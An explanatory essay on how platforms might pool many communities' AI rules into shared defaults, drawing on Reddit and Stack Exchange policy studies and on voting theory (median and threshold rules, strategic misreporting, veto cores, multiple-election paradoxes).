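# How pooling many communities' AI norms can produce defaults few of them want

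## Community norms for AI, shared defaults, and what makes a default unwanted

Many groups now set their own rules for artificial intelligence. An online forum decides whether members may post AI-generated pictures, and a school district decides whether pupils may use a chatbot for homework. Platforms and AI developers need a default for everyone who hasn't set a rule, and they can create one by combining the rules other groups have chosen. The combined default can be stricter or looser than most of those groups wanted, or a mixture that none of them chose.

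Reddit illustrates how much communities' starting rules differ. Volunteer moderators write and enforce the rules of each community, or subreddit, and when text and image generators arrived, Reddit let each subreddit decide whether to accept their output. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) compared the posted rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The researchers used a language model to flag rules about AI, after revising its instructions until its answers nearly matched a human coder's. Between the two dates, the share of subreddits with such a rule rose from 0.6% to 1.2%, and among the largest 1% of subreddits it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

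The researchers then sorted 4,458 individual AI rules by what each one required of members. A rule could fall under several headings, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the rule does | Share of AI rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bans AI content outright | 55.2% | No AI content of any kind |
| Bans it with exceptions | 24.2% | No AI fan art unless a human has substantially edited it |
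| Allows it, often on conditions | 18.5% | AI salsa recipes, if the poster makes the salsa and photographs it |
| Requires disclosure | 18.0% | The title must name the AI service |
| Requires AI content | 1.1% | AI images only |

Some of the rare rules are stranger than they look in the table. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes an anime art forum that accepts only AI-generated work and another forum, r/aiArt, that forbids users to ask whether an image came from an AI tool. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports that r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where people discuss their relationships with chatbots, requires posts outside designated threads to be at least 95% human-written.

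A posted rule is only indirect evidence of what a community values. Moderators often write rules after an incident, so Lloyd and colleagues read AI rules as signs of a past disagreement. Art and celebrity forums make up about a third of the subreddits with AI rules and only 6% of those without. Support groups seldom have AI rules, perhaps because their members already agree.

### From one community's setting to a shared default

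A community here is any group that sets rules for AI use or behaviour among its members, such as a forum, a school district, a company, a state, or a public that a developer consults. Its norm setting is its recorded choice about what an AI system may, must or must not do there.

*UQ* (2025), a test of language models on unsolved questions, reports that sites on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange have different AI policies. Physics, History, Cryptography, Puzzling and the statistics site let members use AI tools if they reference the output properly. Mathematics, Stack Overflow, and Science Fiction & Fantasy forbid AI tools. Suppose the network wanted one setting for any site that had not chosen its own. It would need a pooling rule, a procedure that turns many settings into one. A majority vote over these eight sites would permit AI use with a reference, by five to three. An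 any-ban rule, under which one community's ban is enough to forbid something for all, would produce a ban. Whichever result the network adopted would be the shared default, the setting that applies wherever nobody has chosen otherwise.

Communities usually have more than one setting, and the package is the full combination in force at once. The package matters because settings depend on one another. For example, the people in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI want to talk about AI partners and want to hear about them from humans. A forum that copied only one of these settings would be different from theirs.

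Anyone pooling norms also has to decide how to count communities that have no rule on AI. In late 2024, that was 98.8% of subreddits. Counting them as permitting AI content makes permission by far the most common norm, while excluding them makes an outright ban the most common.

A community can set aside a shared default by choosing something else, whereas a law is binding. Reddit's site-wide content policy is closer to a law, because subreddits must follow it and the company has closed some that did not. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that platforms have mostly brought AI content under binding rules like these by extending the ones they already had, so a post that breaks the rules breaks them however its author made it. A default also differs from an average opinion, because it takes effect where nobody acts, while an average describes people and may not affect anyone.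 Technical standards have a different purpose, which is to let systems work together. For example, a standard for storing an image's origin in its file specifies where software can find that information, but it does not determine whether an illustrators' forum wants the image.

### Who keeps the default

Shared defaults matter because many people don't change them to suit themselves. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. Few had a set of rules in mind when they founded their community. Most looked for a template, and many copied from it. Leaders of wikis and subreddits described adapting what they took, while some Fediverse leaders copied another server's entire rule set and never changed it. Many treated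 mastodon.social, run by the developer of the Mastodon software, as the benchmark.

Part of their motive was reputation, because administrators in the Fediverse can cut off a server they distrust, and familiar rules signal that a new server moderates its content. The researchers deliberately recruited from clusters of communities with similar rules, so the interviews show how copying happens but not how common it is.

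Individual users of AI systems behave in much the same way. Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem before answering, had to select it by hand. With GPT-5, the software began choosing for them, as 9to5Mac (2025) reported. According to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recorded by Willison (2025), the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day then rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of paying Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. A new model came out at the same time, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the automatic choice. Still, when users had to choose for themselves, over 99% of free users did not use a reasoning model on any given day. OpenAI later made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users, with a "Think" button for harder questions, so deeper reasoning again depends partly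 on whether the user presses a button.

In behavioural research, defaults influence choices on average, but the effect varies widely. Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that preselecting an option shifted decisions by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, according to Columbia Business School. Individual results ranged from about −0.5, where people moved away from the default, to 2. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) also cites policy studies in which donation defaults did not raise donations.

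Communities also revise their rules. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the rule histories of 5,225 subreddits from archived web pages and found that a rule set stood unchanged for 378 days on average. A typical subreddit could therefore drop an inherited rule roughly once a year, though it may not reconsider that particular rule each time.

### How far communities' norms overlap

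If communities agreed about nearly everything, pooling their norms would be harmless. The best-known attempt to measure such agreement, *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), predates generative AI. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues gathered 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 subreddits had removed between May 2016 and March 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier to predict whether its moderators would remove a given comment. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether each community would have removed the comments that others had. Finally, they grouped the subreddits whose classifiers agreed, sorted the comments into topics, and had three annotators describe the norm behind each topic.

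Eight norms held nearly everywhere, with at least 96 of the 100 classifiers removing comments that broke them. They include bans on racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks, pornographic links, and abusing or criticising moderators. Another 21 norms belonged to groups of subreddits and 15 to single ones. Two groups, 21 subreddits in all, tended to remove comments that only said thank you. r/askscience removed theories remembered from high-school science. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants emerged as a ground for removal in one group of just three subreddits, r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool.

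These counts are rough. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed removals and false alarms) of 71.4%. The method extracted ten topics per group, and the annotators could not name the norm behind 32 of the 100 topics. A classifier also cannot learn a norm that nobody has broken. The study therefore shows only that hostility towards immigrants did not stand out in what 97 communities removed, not that those communities welcomed it.

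One of the eight "shared" norms, the removal of opposing views about Donald Trump, combines two opposite rules. Some subreddits removed pro-Trump views, and others removed anti-Trump views.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggested that the widely held norms could serve as "sensible defaults" for new communities. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, later described the same data with a bar of 85 classifiers out of 100 and listed the same eight norms. The lower bar changes what one can infer about the norms as a package. Suppose there is one comment for each of the eight norms. If at least 96 classifiers reject each comment, at most 4 accept each one, so at most 8 × 4 = 32 accept any of them and at least 68 reject all eight. With a bar of 85, up to 8 × 15 = 120 classifiers could accept at least one comment, which is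 more than there are communities, so in the worst case no community would enforce the whole list. Reddit was probably far from that worst case, but strong support for each norm does not establish support for all eight together.

Communities agree even less about what they reward. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to label what made highly upvoted comments popular in 80 subreddits. Of the 72 values in the 2022 sample, only humour and being relatable appeared in at least three-quarters of the communities, while 49 appeared in under a quarter. A hand check upheld 77% of the model's labels. Even the near-universal prohibitions have exceptions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) notes that some subreddits explicitly permit vulgar or sexualised comments.

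### What exists and what is still hypothetical

Some communities have their own AI rules, and communities copy rules from one another. Pooled moderation exists at least as a research prototype. *Crossmod* (2019) used a large set of past moderator decisions from across Reddit to flag comments, and its developers tested it in a controlled setting that simulated live conversations from two large subreddits. Social media users have pooled their bans through shared blocklists, and AI developers have consulted members of the public on the principles, or "constitution", that a model learns from. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that platforms offer new communities default rules suited to their type, but this remains a proposal.

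No published study appears to measure the whole process in one deployed AI system: collecting many communities' AI settings, combining them by a stated rule, applying the result to everyone who had not chosen, and then using those communities' later settings as new input. Claims about the whole process are extrapolated from evidence about its parts, and that evidence varies widely in quality.

### Four tests of an unwanted default

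People may call a default unwanted for any of four reasons, and one can apply without the others.

The simplest complaint about a default is that most communities would prefer another setting. If Stack Exchange pooled its sites' policies by the any-ban rule, the next site to open would start with a ban on AI answers, although five of the eight existing sites had decided against one. But a community's setting may not reflect what its members want. Moderators on nearly all of the 100 subreddits in the 2018 study removed criticism of moderators, and ordinary members might well have voted to allow it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues list this norm among the problematic ones.

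A default can also combine settings that are each popular into a package no community chose. For example, three forums might set rules on AI text, AI images and AI-edited photographs. The first allows only text and images, the second only text and edited photographs, and the third only images and edited photographs. Two of the three forums allow each kind of content, so a majority vote on each kind would allow all three, a combination every forum had ruled out.

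The third complaint is that a default survives only because it is already there. This is hard to establish because people who like a default and people who ignore it both leave it in place. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that tried to separate the two. When the researchers required people to choose a search engine, Bing gained hardly any share from Google, which suggests that preselection alone does not explain Google's lead. Yet many Google users whose default was switched to Bing did not switch back, and many who were paid to try Bing came to like it more and preferred to keep it. Requiring an active choice is therefore also an imperfect test, since people choose based on what they believe about options they have never used. For AI rules, one could give some new moderators a blank field and others a pre-filled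 one, swap the pre-filled setting halfway through, and measure how much of the difference lasts once both groups have used the alternatives.

The last complaint is that a default severely harms a minority, which can be missed entirely by counting how many communities object. A default built only from norms that nearly all the 2018 subreddits enforced would have contained no specific rule against hostility towards Muslims and immigrants. Most communities might not have objected, but the users targeted by that hostility would have been harmed. Someone has to judge which harms are severe, because pooling rules don't determine this.

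A strict default can pass all four tests. One example is moderation software that deletes racist and homophobic slurs in every new subreddit unless the moderators turn the function off. At least 96 of the 100 classifiers would have removed such comments. If the default also covered the other seven near-universal norms, at least 68 classifiers would still reject the sample comments for all eight. Moderators were removing slurs, unpaid, before any such software could do it for them, although Reddit's site-wide policies also encouraged this. A person who may not post a slur loses little, and a forum on the history of language can change the setting.

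Pooling can also produce a loose default that few communities want. Suppose one forum allows AI images without a label, but only of invented characters. Another allows AI images of real people, but only with a label. Every other forum forbids both. If a platform pools these settings under an any-permission rule, which allows something for all forums when one permits it, the default for new forums will allow unlabelled fakes of real people. Nearly every forum would have preferred something else, and none chose the combination. If founders keep the default only because they never open the settings page, it fails the third test too. The people pictured are harmed, most gravely when the fakes are nude images made without their consent. If the platform had required half the forums to permit something before allowing it for all, neither permission would have spread.

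## How the pooling rule decides how strict the default is

The same community settings can produce a lenient default or a complete ban, depending on how a platform combines them. Suppose five communities choose how strictly a forum controls AI images, on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a complete ban), and their choices are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

| Pooling rule | Shared default | Communities that wanted it looser | Communities that wanted it stricter |
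|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Median (the middle setting) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean (the average) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The minimum and the maximum each leave the decision to one community. The mean gives every community some influence, but a single community far from the rest can move it a lot. If the community at 10 had chosen 5, the mean would fall from 4 to 3, while the median would stay at 3. The median would also win a majority vote against any other setting. For example, the communities at 1, 2 and 3 would vote for it over 4. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) traces this result to Duncan Black's work in 1948.

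Organisations still use the mean for most numerical judgements, including paper reviews and teaching evaluations. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons: the mean can produce better estimates, it is easier to explain than some versions of the median, and some policymakers think outliers should influence the result. The last reason matters for AI norms because the community at 10 may be an outlier because AI images harm its members more than they harm people in other communities.

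### Why a community might exaggerate

So far, every community has reported the setting it actually wants. Under the mean, a community can often bring the default closer to that setting by exaggerating. If the community at 3 reports 0, the total drops from 20 to 17 and the default moves from 4 to 3.4. Under the median, the default is already 3, and the same exaggeration would lower it to 2, because the reports would become 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10.

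The other communities can exaggerate too. Once the community at 3 has reported 0, the community at 4 can report 7, which returns the mean to 4. The communities at 1 and 2 then both report 0, and the mean falls to 3.4 again. The community at 4 then reports 10, which brings the mean back to 4. The reports are now 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no community can get a better result by changing only its own report.

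Li and colleagues prove that such extreme reports are normal when the default is the mean of the reports. If all participants want different values, then in any equilibrium where each settles on one report, at most one reports anything other than an extreme. Participants can reach such an equilibrium by reacting to one another's reports, without knowing what the others really want.

In the example, the default is the same as it would have been with honest reports, but this is a coincidence. If the fifth community had wanted 5 instead of 10, honest reports would have given a mean of 3, and exaggeration would have raised it to 4. Exaggeration also makes it look to the platform as if three communities want no restriction and two want a complete ban, although four of the five wanted something between 1 and 4.

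Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) asked laboratory participants to divide a fixed budget among public projects. Under the mean, participants voted for extremes when the best strategy was easy to identify. Theory predicts frequent honest voting under a version of the median, but the results for that rule were mixed.

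If the platform pools the rules that forums enforce, moderators probably have less reason to exaggerate than these participants did, because a forum that wants a strictness of 3 would have to enforce 0 itself to pull the default down. The incentive to exaggerate is much stronger if the platform asks communities what the default should be and lets them keep their own rules whatever they answer.

### Which rules reward honesty

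Under the median, a community that wants a stricter default can't get one by exaggerating its request. It is already on the strict side of the median, so a stricter request doesn't change the result. A looser request can only make the default looser. The median is therefore strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting what it wants.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified which other rules have this property, among those that treat all participants alike and never choose a setting when everyone would prefer another. Every such strategy-proof rule adds some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of participants, to the participants' reports and selects the median of them all. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call the fixed ballots "phantom" votes because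 nobody casts them.

Five communities can have four phantom votes. Two at 0 and two at 10 cancel out, leaving the ordinary median of 3. Three at 10 and one at 0 give a default of 4, the second-strictest of the communities' settings. Four at 10 give the maximum, and four at 0 give the minimum. The maximum is just as resistant to lying as the median, even though four of the five communities find it too strict. A platform can get honest reports at almost any level of strictness, so it needs some other reason to choose one level over another.

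Moulin's result depends on preferences being single-peaked, meaning that each community has one favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Many AI rules plausibly fit this description, but some don't. A forum's moderators might want a complete ban and, failing that, no rule at all, because a rule against "mostly AI" images would leave them arguing about every post. Suppose this forum is the one at 10 in the example. If it honestly reports 10, the median is 3. If it reports 0, the reports become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the median is 2. The forum prefers 2 because it is closer to no rule, so it gains by misreporting its preference.

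Redesigning the pooling rule cannot fully remove the problem. Jennings and colleagues explain that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when preferences are unrestricted. With at least three possible settings, the only strategy-proof rules that leave every setting achievable are dictatorships, in which one participant always gets its way.

Rollmann points out in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that, even when preferences are single-peaked, honest reporting is only one of many equilibria under the median, and some of the others are bad for everyone. For example, if all five communities report 0, the median is 0 and no community can change it alone, even though all five would prefer 1. The mean has a single equilibrium, and no alternative would be better for everyone. I think this objection to the median is fairly mild, since the communities would all have to misreport for no benefit,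 but it could matter if most of them copied the same template without thinking.

Making a pooling rule strategy-proof, so that no one gains by misreporting their preferences, can also make its results worse. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They prove that a single strategic participant can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad, but also that, in the worst case, any fully strategy-proof method with *k* participants achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit. Their own method, which uses a median, avoids this limit, but it is only approximately strategy-proof and relies on extra assumptions. The trade-off is milder when the default is a single number. If preferences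 are single-peaked, the median is fully strategy-proof and also minimises the total distance between the default and the communities' favourite settings.

### When one ban or one permission is enough

Many AI rules either allow a use or forbid it. For these rules, Moulin's phantom votes determine how many communities must ban a use before the default does. With two phantom votes for a ban and two against, three of the five communities must ban it. With four phantom votes for a ban, one community is enough, which is the any-ban rule. A film distributor would be applying the same rule if it cut a single print until every local censor accepted it.

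The any-ban rule becomes very strict as the number of communities grows, even if each community is permissive. Suppose 50 communities each independently ban a random 5% of possible uses. A given use has a 95% chance of being allowed by each community, so its chance of being allowed by all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. The default therefore forbids over 92% of uses, although each community bans only 5%. With 14 communities, it forbids more than half.

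Under a threshold rule, the default bans a use only if a minimum number of communities ban it, and it quickly becomes less strict as that minimum rises. The table shows this for the same 50 communities.

| Bans needed, out of 50 communities | Share of uses the default forbids |
|---|---|
| 1 (any-ban rule) | 92.3% |
| 2 | 72.1% |
| 3 | 45.9% |
| 5 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 0.02% |

People who run shared blocklists on social media also have to choose a threshold like this. In this example, choosing between one ban and five matters far more than choosing between ten and a majority, because almost no use has even ten bans.

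The any-permission rule has the opposite effect, because it allows a use for everybody if even one community permits it. If 50 communities each permit a random 5% of uses, the rule allows about 92% of uses, although each community forbids 95% of them.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the same arithmetic more generally. Several agents can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want the best for everyone, but each makes an independent error in estimating the action's value. If each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the probability that at least one of *N* agents acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If the action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, *p* is about 16%, and the chance that somebody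 acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. The unilateralist's curse is this tendency for harmful actions to happen too often because the most optimistic agent decides.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider cases where any agent can block an action, as with a veto in the United Nations Security Council. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so good actions happen too rarely. The any-permission rule corresponds to the original curse, and the any-ban rule corresponds to the veto version.

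The agents in the model disagree because some of them are wrong about a single true value, but communities can choose opposite rules without any of them being wrong. An illustrators' forum may be right to ban AI images for its members, and an AI art forum may be right to allow them. This becomes a problem when the pooling rule applies one forum's choice to everyone else.

In one version of the model, agents do best if they become more cautious as their number grows, acting only when an action seems clearly good. For communities, the equivalent would be softening bans that suit their own members to protect strangers from the any-ban rule. Changing the pooling rule seems much more sensible. A majority vote, which Bostrom and colleagues also suggest, works like taking the median estimate, so one outlier has little effect.

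*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted without general approval have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it is "not at all clear" that more conformity would have improved history. They suggest that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons, and that the curse may have partly corrected for this. With AI norms, most of the benefit of independence doesn't require an any-permission rule, because a forum can try something new under its own setting and others can copy it if it goes well.

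Both 92% figures depend on communities choosing independently, and real communities don't. If all 50 communities banned the same 5% of uses, the any-ban rule would forbid only that 5%. If they formed five independent groups of ten, with identical bans within each group, about 77% of uses (0.95⁵) would stay allowed. In a more realistic mixture, half of each community's bans come from a core that all 50 share, and the other half are random. About 27% of uses then stay allowed, compared with 7.7% under full independence.

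The Reddit evidence suggests that communities share some norms but not others. Nearly all the studied subreddits enforced the same eight norms, while many other norms belonged to a few subreddits or just one. Under the any-ban rule, this overlap makes bans accumulate more slowly, because the shared norms add nothing new after the first community. Bans still accumulate, because each further community brings some of its own. The same holds for permissions under the any-permission rule.

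### Majorities, minorities and collective consent

A threshold rule prevents one unusual community from deciding for everybody, but it treats a mild objection the same as a strong one. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues look for rules that consider both the number of objectors and the strength of their shared objection. Each voter ranks a set of options and says which ones are acceptable. The pooling rule then gives collective consent to some, all or none of them. The voters could be communities, and the options could be uses of AI or different versions of a rule.

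The simplest pooling rule accepts every option that a fixed share of voters approve. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option separately and meet three modest requirements: treating voters alike, treating equivalent options alike, and never rejecting a previously accepted option because more voters approve it. This is a strong argument for thresholds if one wants a simple standard. But under a majority threshold, 40 communities out of 100 cannot block anything the other 60 approve, however badly it would affect the 40.

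A proportional veto gives each group blocking power according to its size. In the version that Dong and colleagues call the disapproval veto core, a group of *s* voters out of *n* can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer more than a share 1 − *s*/*n* of the options to it. For example, 25 communities out of 100 would have to agree that more than 75% of the options are better. With ten options, this means at least eight, so 25 communities that share the same bottom two options can block both if they all find them unacceptable.

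This protects groups that agree with one another, but it can let through an option that most voters reject. Suppose there are four options, and 60 of 100 communities find option D unacceptable. Twenty of them think A is even worse, another 20 think B is, and the last 20 think C is. No option is preferred to D by all 60, so they cannot block it together. Any two of the groups have 40 members and agree on only one better option, but they would need at least three. Each group of 20 has two options it prefers to D, but it would need all four. D therefore receives consent with only 40% approval.

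The two rules fail in opposite ways because they use different information. A majority threshold depends only on the number of objectors, not on which alternatives they prefer. The proportional veto depends on how far objectors agree about the alternatives, so a large but divided opposition can have no effect. Doubling every group's veto power would let any majority block an option, but it would also double the power of tiny groups.

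Dong and colleagues propose a compromise, the approval-weighted veto core. It calculates a group's blocking power by dividing its size by the number of voters who approve of the option, rather than by the total number of voters. A group of 25 facing 75 supporters has a blocking power of about 33%, so to block the option, its members must agree that more than 67% of the options are better. If only 50 voters support the option, the same group has a power of 50% and must agree that just over half of the options are better. Small groups gain little from this change. Ten objectors facing 90 supporters have a power of 11%, compared with 10% under the proportional veto. Objectors who outnumber the supporters can always block the option.

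The approval-weighted compromise sometimes approves nothing. Moulin showed in 1981 that proportional veto power is the most that groups can have if at least one option is guaranteed to survive. The approval-weighted rule gives them slightly more, and it also requires majority support. A platform using it would need to decide separately what happens when no option is approved, and that decision could determine how strict the default is.

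### How the rules performed on judgements of AI answers

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets, including CoVal, which OpenAI released in January 2026. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries each ranked four possible chatbot answers to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They could also reject answers as unacceptable. Dong and colleagues kept the prompts where at least one person had rejected an answer, which left 319 small elections with four options each.

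| Rule | Accepted an answer with under half approval | Accepted an answer that a minority could block |
|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 of 319 | 50 of 319 |
| Proportional veto | 52 of 319 | 0 of 319 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 of 319 | 0 of 319 |

The zeros follow from how the rules work, so the interesting numbers are 50 and 52. "A minority could block" means that the minority had enough power under the proportional veto to block an answer. With four answers and a majority in favour, this requires more than a quarter of the participants to reject the answer and rank it last. The majority threshold overrode such a minority in about 16% of the elections, and the proportional veto accepted an answer without majority approval about equally often.

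These results show that both failures occur with real opinions about AI, not only in invented examples. The percentages don't estimate how often pooled community norms would go wrong, because the participants were individuals judging chatbot answers and the researchers had left out every prompt on which nobody objected. The elections were also small. About 17 people on average rated the criteria for a prompt, so a blocking minority may have been only five people.

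Dong and colleagues also argue that an option shouldn't receive consent if a clearly better one exists. In 175 of the CoVal elections, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone, but in 132 of those the approval-weighted rule also accepted a contested answer. A filter based on head-to-head comparisons removed all of these contested answers. Such a filter makes sense when a platform has to choose between rival versions of one rule, but less so for a list of permitted uses, because everyone accepting AI spell-checking is no reason to forbid AI translation.

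The analysis assumes that voters are honest and doesn't settle how the rules would perform if they weren't. Exaggeration could matter because a group with 30% of the votes can block an answer it ranks last out of four, but not one it ranks third. The group could block its third choice by ranking it last, but it would then lose its veto over the answer it liked least.

### Whether severe harms justify an any-ban rule

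There is a serious argument for letting one community's ban bind everyone in some cases. If wrongly allowing a use could kill many people and wrongly forbidding it would cause only inconvenience, waiting for a majority seems reckless. A specialist community may also notice a danger that others don't understand.

However, the easiest examples don't really support the any-ban rule. Nearly every community would forbid sexual images of children, so any sensible threshold would produce the same ban. The choice of rule matters when communities disagree. For example, a virology forum might allow detailed laboratory advice about a dangerous virus, while a general forum might forbid it.

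In those cases, the platform may learn very little from a single ban. In the earlier example, 50 communities each ban a random 5% of harmless uses, so about 92% of harmless uses attract at least one ban. If one use in 1,000 is severely harmful, and every such use also attracts at least one ban, then learning that somebody has banned a use raises the probability of severe harm from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1.08 in 1,000. If the higher probability is enough to justify forbidding the use, the original probability very nearly was too, so the platform had little need to ask the communities.

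More bans are much better evidence of severe harm, provided communities can recognise it. If half of them would independently ban a severely harmful use, almost every such use would get at least ten bans, while only about one harmless use in 6,000 would. A use with ten or more bans would have about an 86% chance of being severely harmful. Ten out of 50 is still far below a majority, so a platform can be very cautious without giving every community a veto.

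This reasoning fails when only a few communities can see the harm. The one virology forum among 50 general forums may be right about a virus, and a certain kind of abuse may affect only one small group. Raising the threshold would override the best-informed objectors. A proportional veto doesn't necessarily help, since a group with 2% of the votes gets only 2% of the blocking power. Giving particular communities a veto over subjects where they have relevant knowledge or bear most of the harm would be better.

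Another possibility is to define a narrow class of severe harms in advance, apply the any-ban rule inside it, and use a threshold for everything else. This keeps one forum's dislike of AI poetry from becoming a rule for everyone. But someone has to define the class, and using the any-ban rule to do it would bring the original problem back. If 50 communities could each independently add a random 5% of uses to the list of severe harms, the list would cover about 92% of all uses. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety limit excludes, who set it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. It also says that in high-stakes settings, both the limit and the pooling rule may need public or institutional justification.

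## How pooling settings one by one can yield a package no community chose

Majority votes on separate settings can allow a combination that every community rejects, as in the earlier example of three forums' rules on AI text, images and edited photographs. This matters more when the combination is risky. Suppose three communities each decide whether an AI assistant may give medical advice, whether it may remember past chats and whether it may serve under-16s.

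| Community | Medical advice | Memory | Under-16s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' forum | Allow | Allow | Forbid |
| Youth helpline | Allow | Forbid | Allow |
| School district | Forbid | Allow | Allow |
| Majority | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The patients' forum wants health advice and stored history, because its adult members don't want to explain a long illness again in every chat. The helpline answers teenagers' health questions but keeps no history that a parent might find. The school district wants a tutor that remembers each pupil's progress, but it leaves health to the school nurse. All three think it too risky to give children medical advice and also store their questions. The default allows this anyway, because health advice and stored history are decided separately and each passes by two to one.

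Majority voting can also forbid too much. Suppose a patients' forum allows only medical advice, a writers' group allows only memory, and a school allows only use by under-16s. Each loses the vote two to one, so the default forbids all three, although every community wanted to allow one of them.

A different threshold would not help, because each use in the table has exactly two permissions. If the platform requires one or two permissions, it allows everything, and if it requires three, it forbids everything. Any rule that only counts permissions, and counts them the same way for each setting, has to treat the three uses alike, even though every community wanted to treat them differently.

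### The paradox of multiple elections

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, showed that when people vote on three propositions separately, the winning combination can be the one the fewest voters chose. A draft by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker includes a more extreme example with four propositions, which also applies to AI settings. Suppose 11 communities vote on four uses of AI. Eight forbid only one use each, with two communities against each use, and the other three forbid all four. Each use passes by six votes to five, so the default allows all four. No community chose that package, and the most common choice was to forbid all four.

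Still, a default that is nobody's first choice isn't necessarily bad. Eight of those 11 communities agree with the pooled default on three out of four settings. In 1993, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the NAFTA trade agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both. If the two bills were largely unrelated, the small overlap is no reason to doubt either result.

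Pooling settings one by one causes trouble when the settings interact. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, call a voter's preferences dependent if the result on one proposition would change what the voter wants on another. A voter might, for example, support longer prison sentences only if the state also builds more prisons. That voter can't express the condition by voting yes or no on each proposition separately.

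AI settings can easily depend on each other. Suppose 100 communities vote separately on whether an assistant may serve under-16s and whether it must alert parents to signs of danger. Forty-nine want both, 48 want neither, and three want to serve under-16s without alerts. Serving under-16s passes by 52 to 48, and alerts fail by 51 to 49. The default is then to serve under-16s without alerts, which only three communities wanted and the other 97 may well consider the worst of the four possible combinations.

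The best real data come from the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County in California's 1990 election. Brams and colleagues found that none of these ballots matched the county's results on all 28 statewide propositions. This is less surprising than it sounds, because there are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so over 99% of the possible combinations must have received no votes.

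Three environmental propositions on the same ballot, which would have funded forests, water projects and parks, are more informative because only eight combinations were possible. Forests and parks won in the county and water lost, but only 5.9% of voters had chosen that combination, making it the fifth most common of the eight. All three propositions were supported by 25.8% of voters and opposed by 25.3%. Brams and colleagues call the result a dubious compromise. But the ballots don't show how much people disliked it, and someone who wanted all three projects probably preferred two of them to none.

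### Losing on most settings

In Anscombe's paradox, most voters disagree with the outcome of most votes. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described it in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). The patients' forum, writers' group and school each allow a different one of the three uses. If two communities that allow all three uses join them, each use has three permissions out of five, so the default switches from forbidding all three to allowing all three. But the original three communities, a majority, each disagree with the new default on two of the three settings.

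Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) use the same pattern of five voters in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. They point out that if each voter supports whichever package matches more of its own choices, the reverse of the majority package would win a direct vote by three to two. A platform could therefore adopt the majority position on every setting and then lose a vote to a proposal to reverse them all.

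Now suppose that instead of asking about each setting, the platform offers the five communities two presets, one allowing all three uses and one forbidding all three, and each community picks the closer match. The restrictive preset wins by three to two, even though for each use, most communities would allow it. This is the Ostrogorski paradox. Kelly (1989), in *The Ostrogorski Paradox*, explains that the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had warned in 1902 against mixing many issues in a single contest. Some later writers also use the name when the winning preset is on the minority side of most settings but not all.

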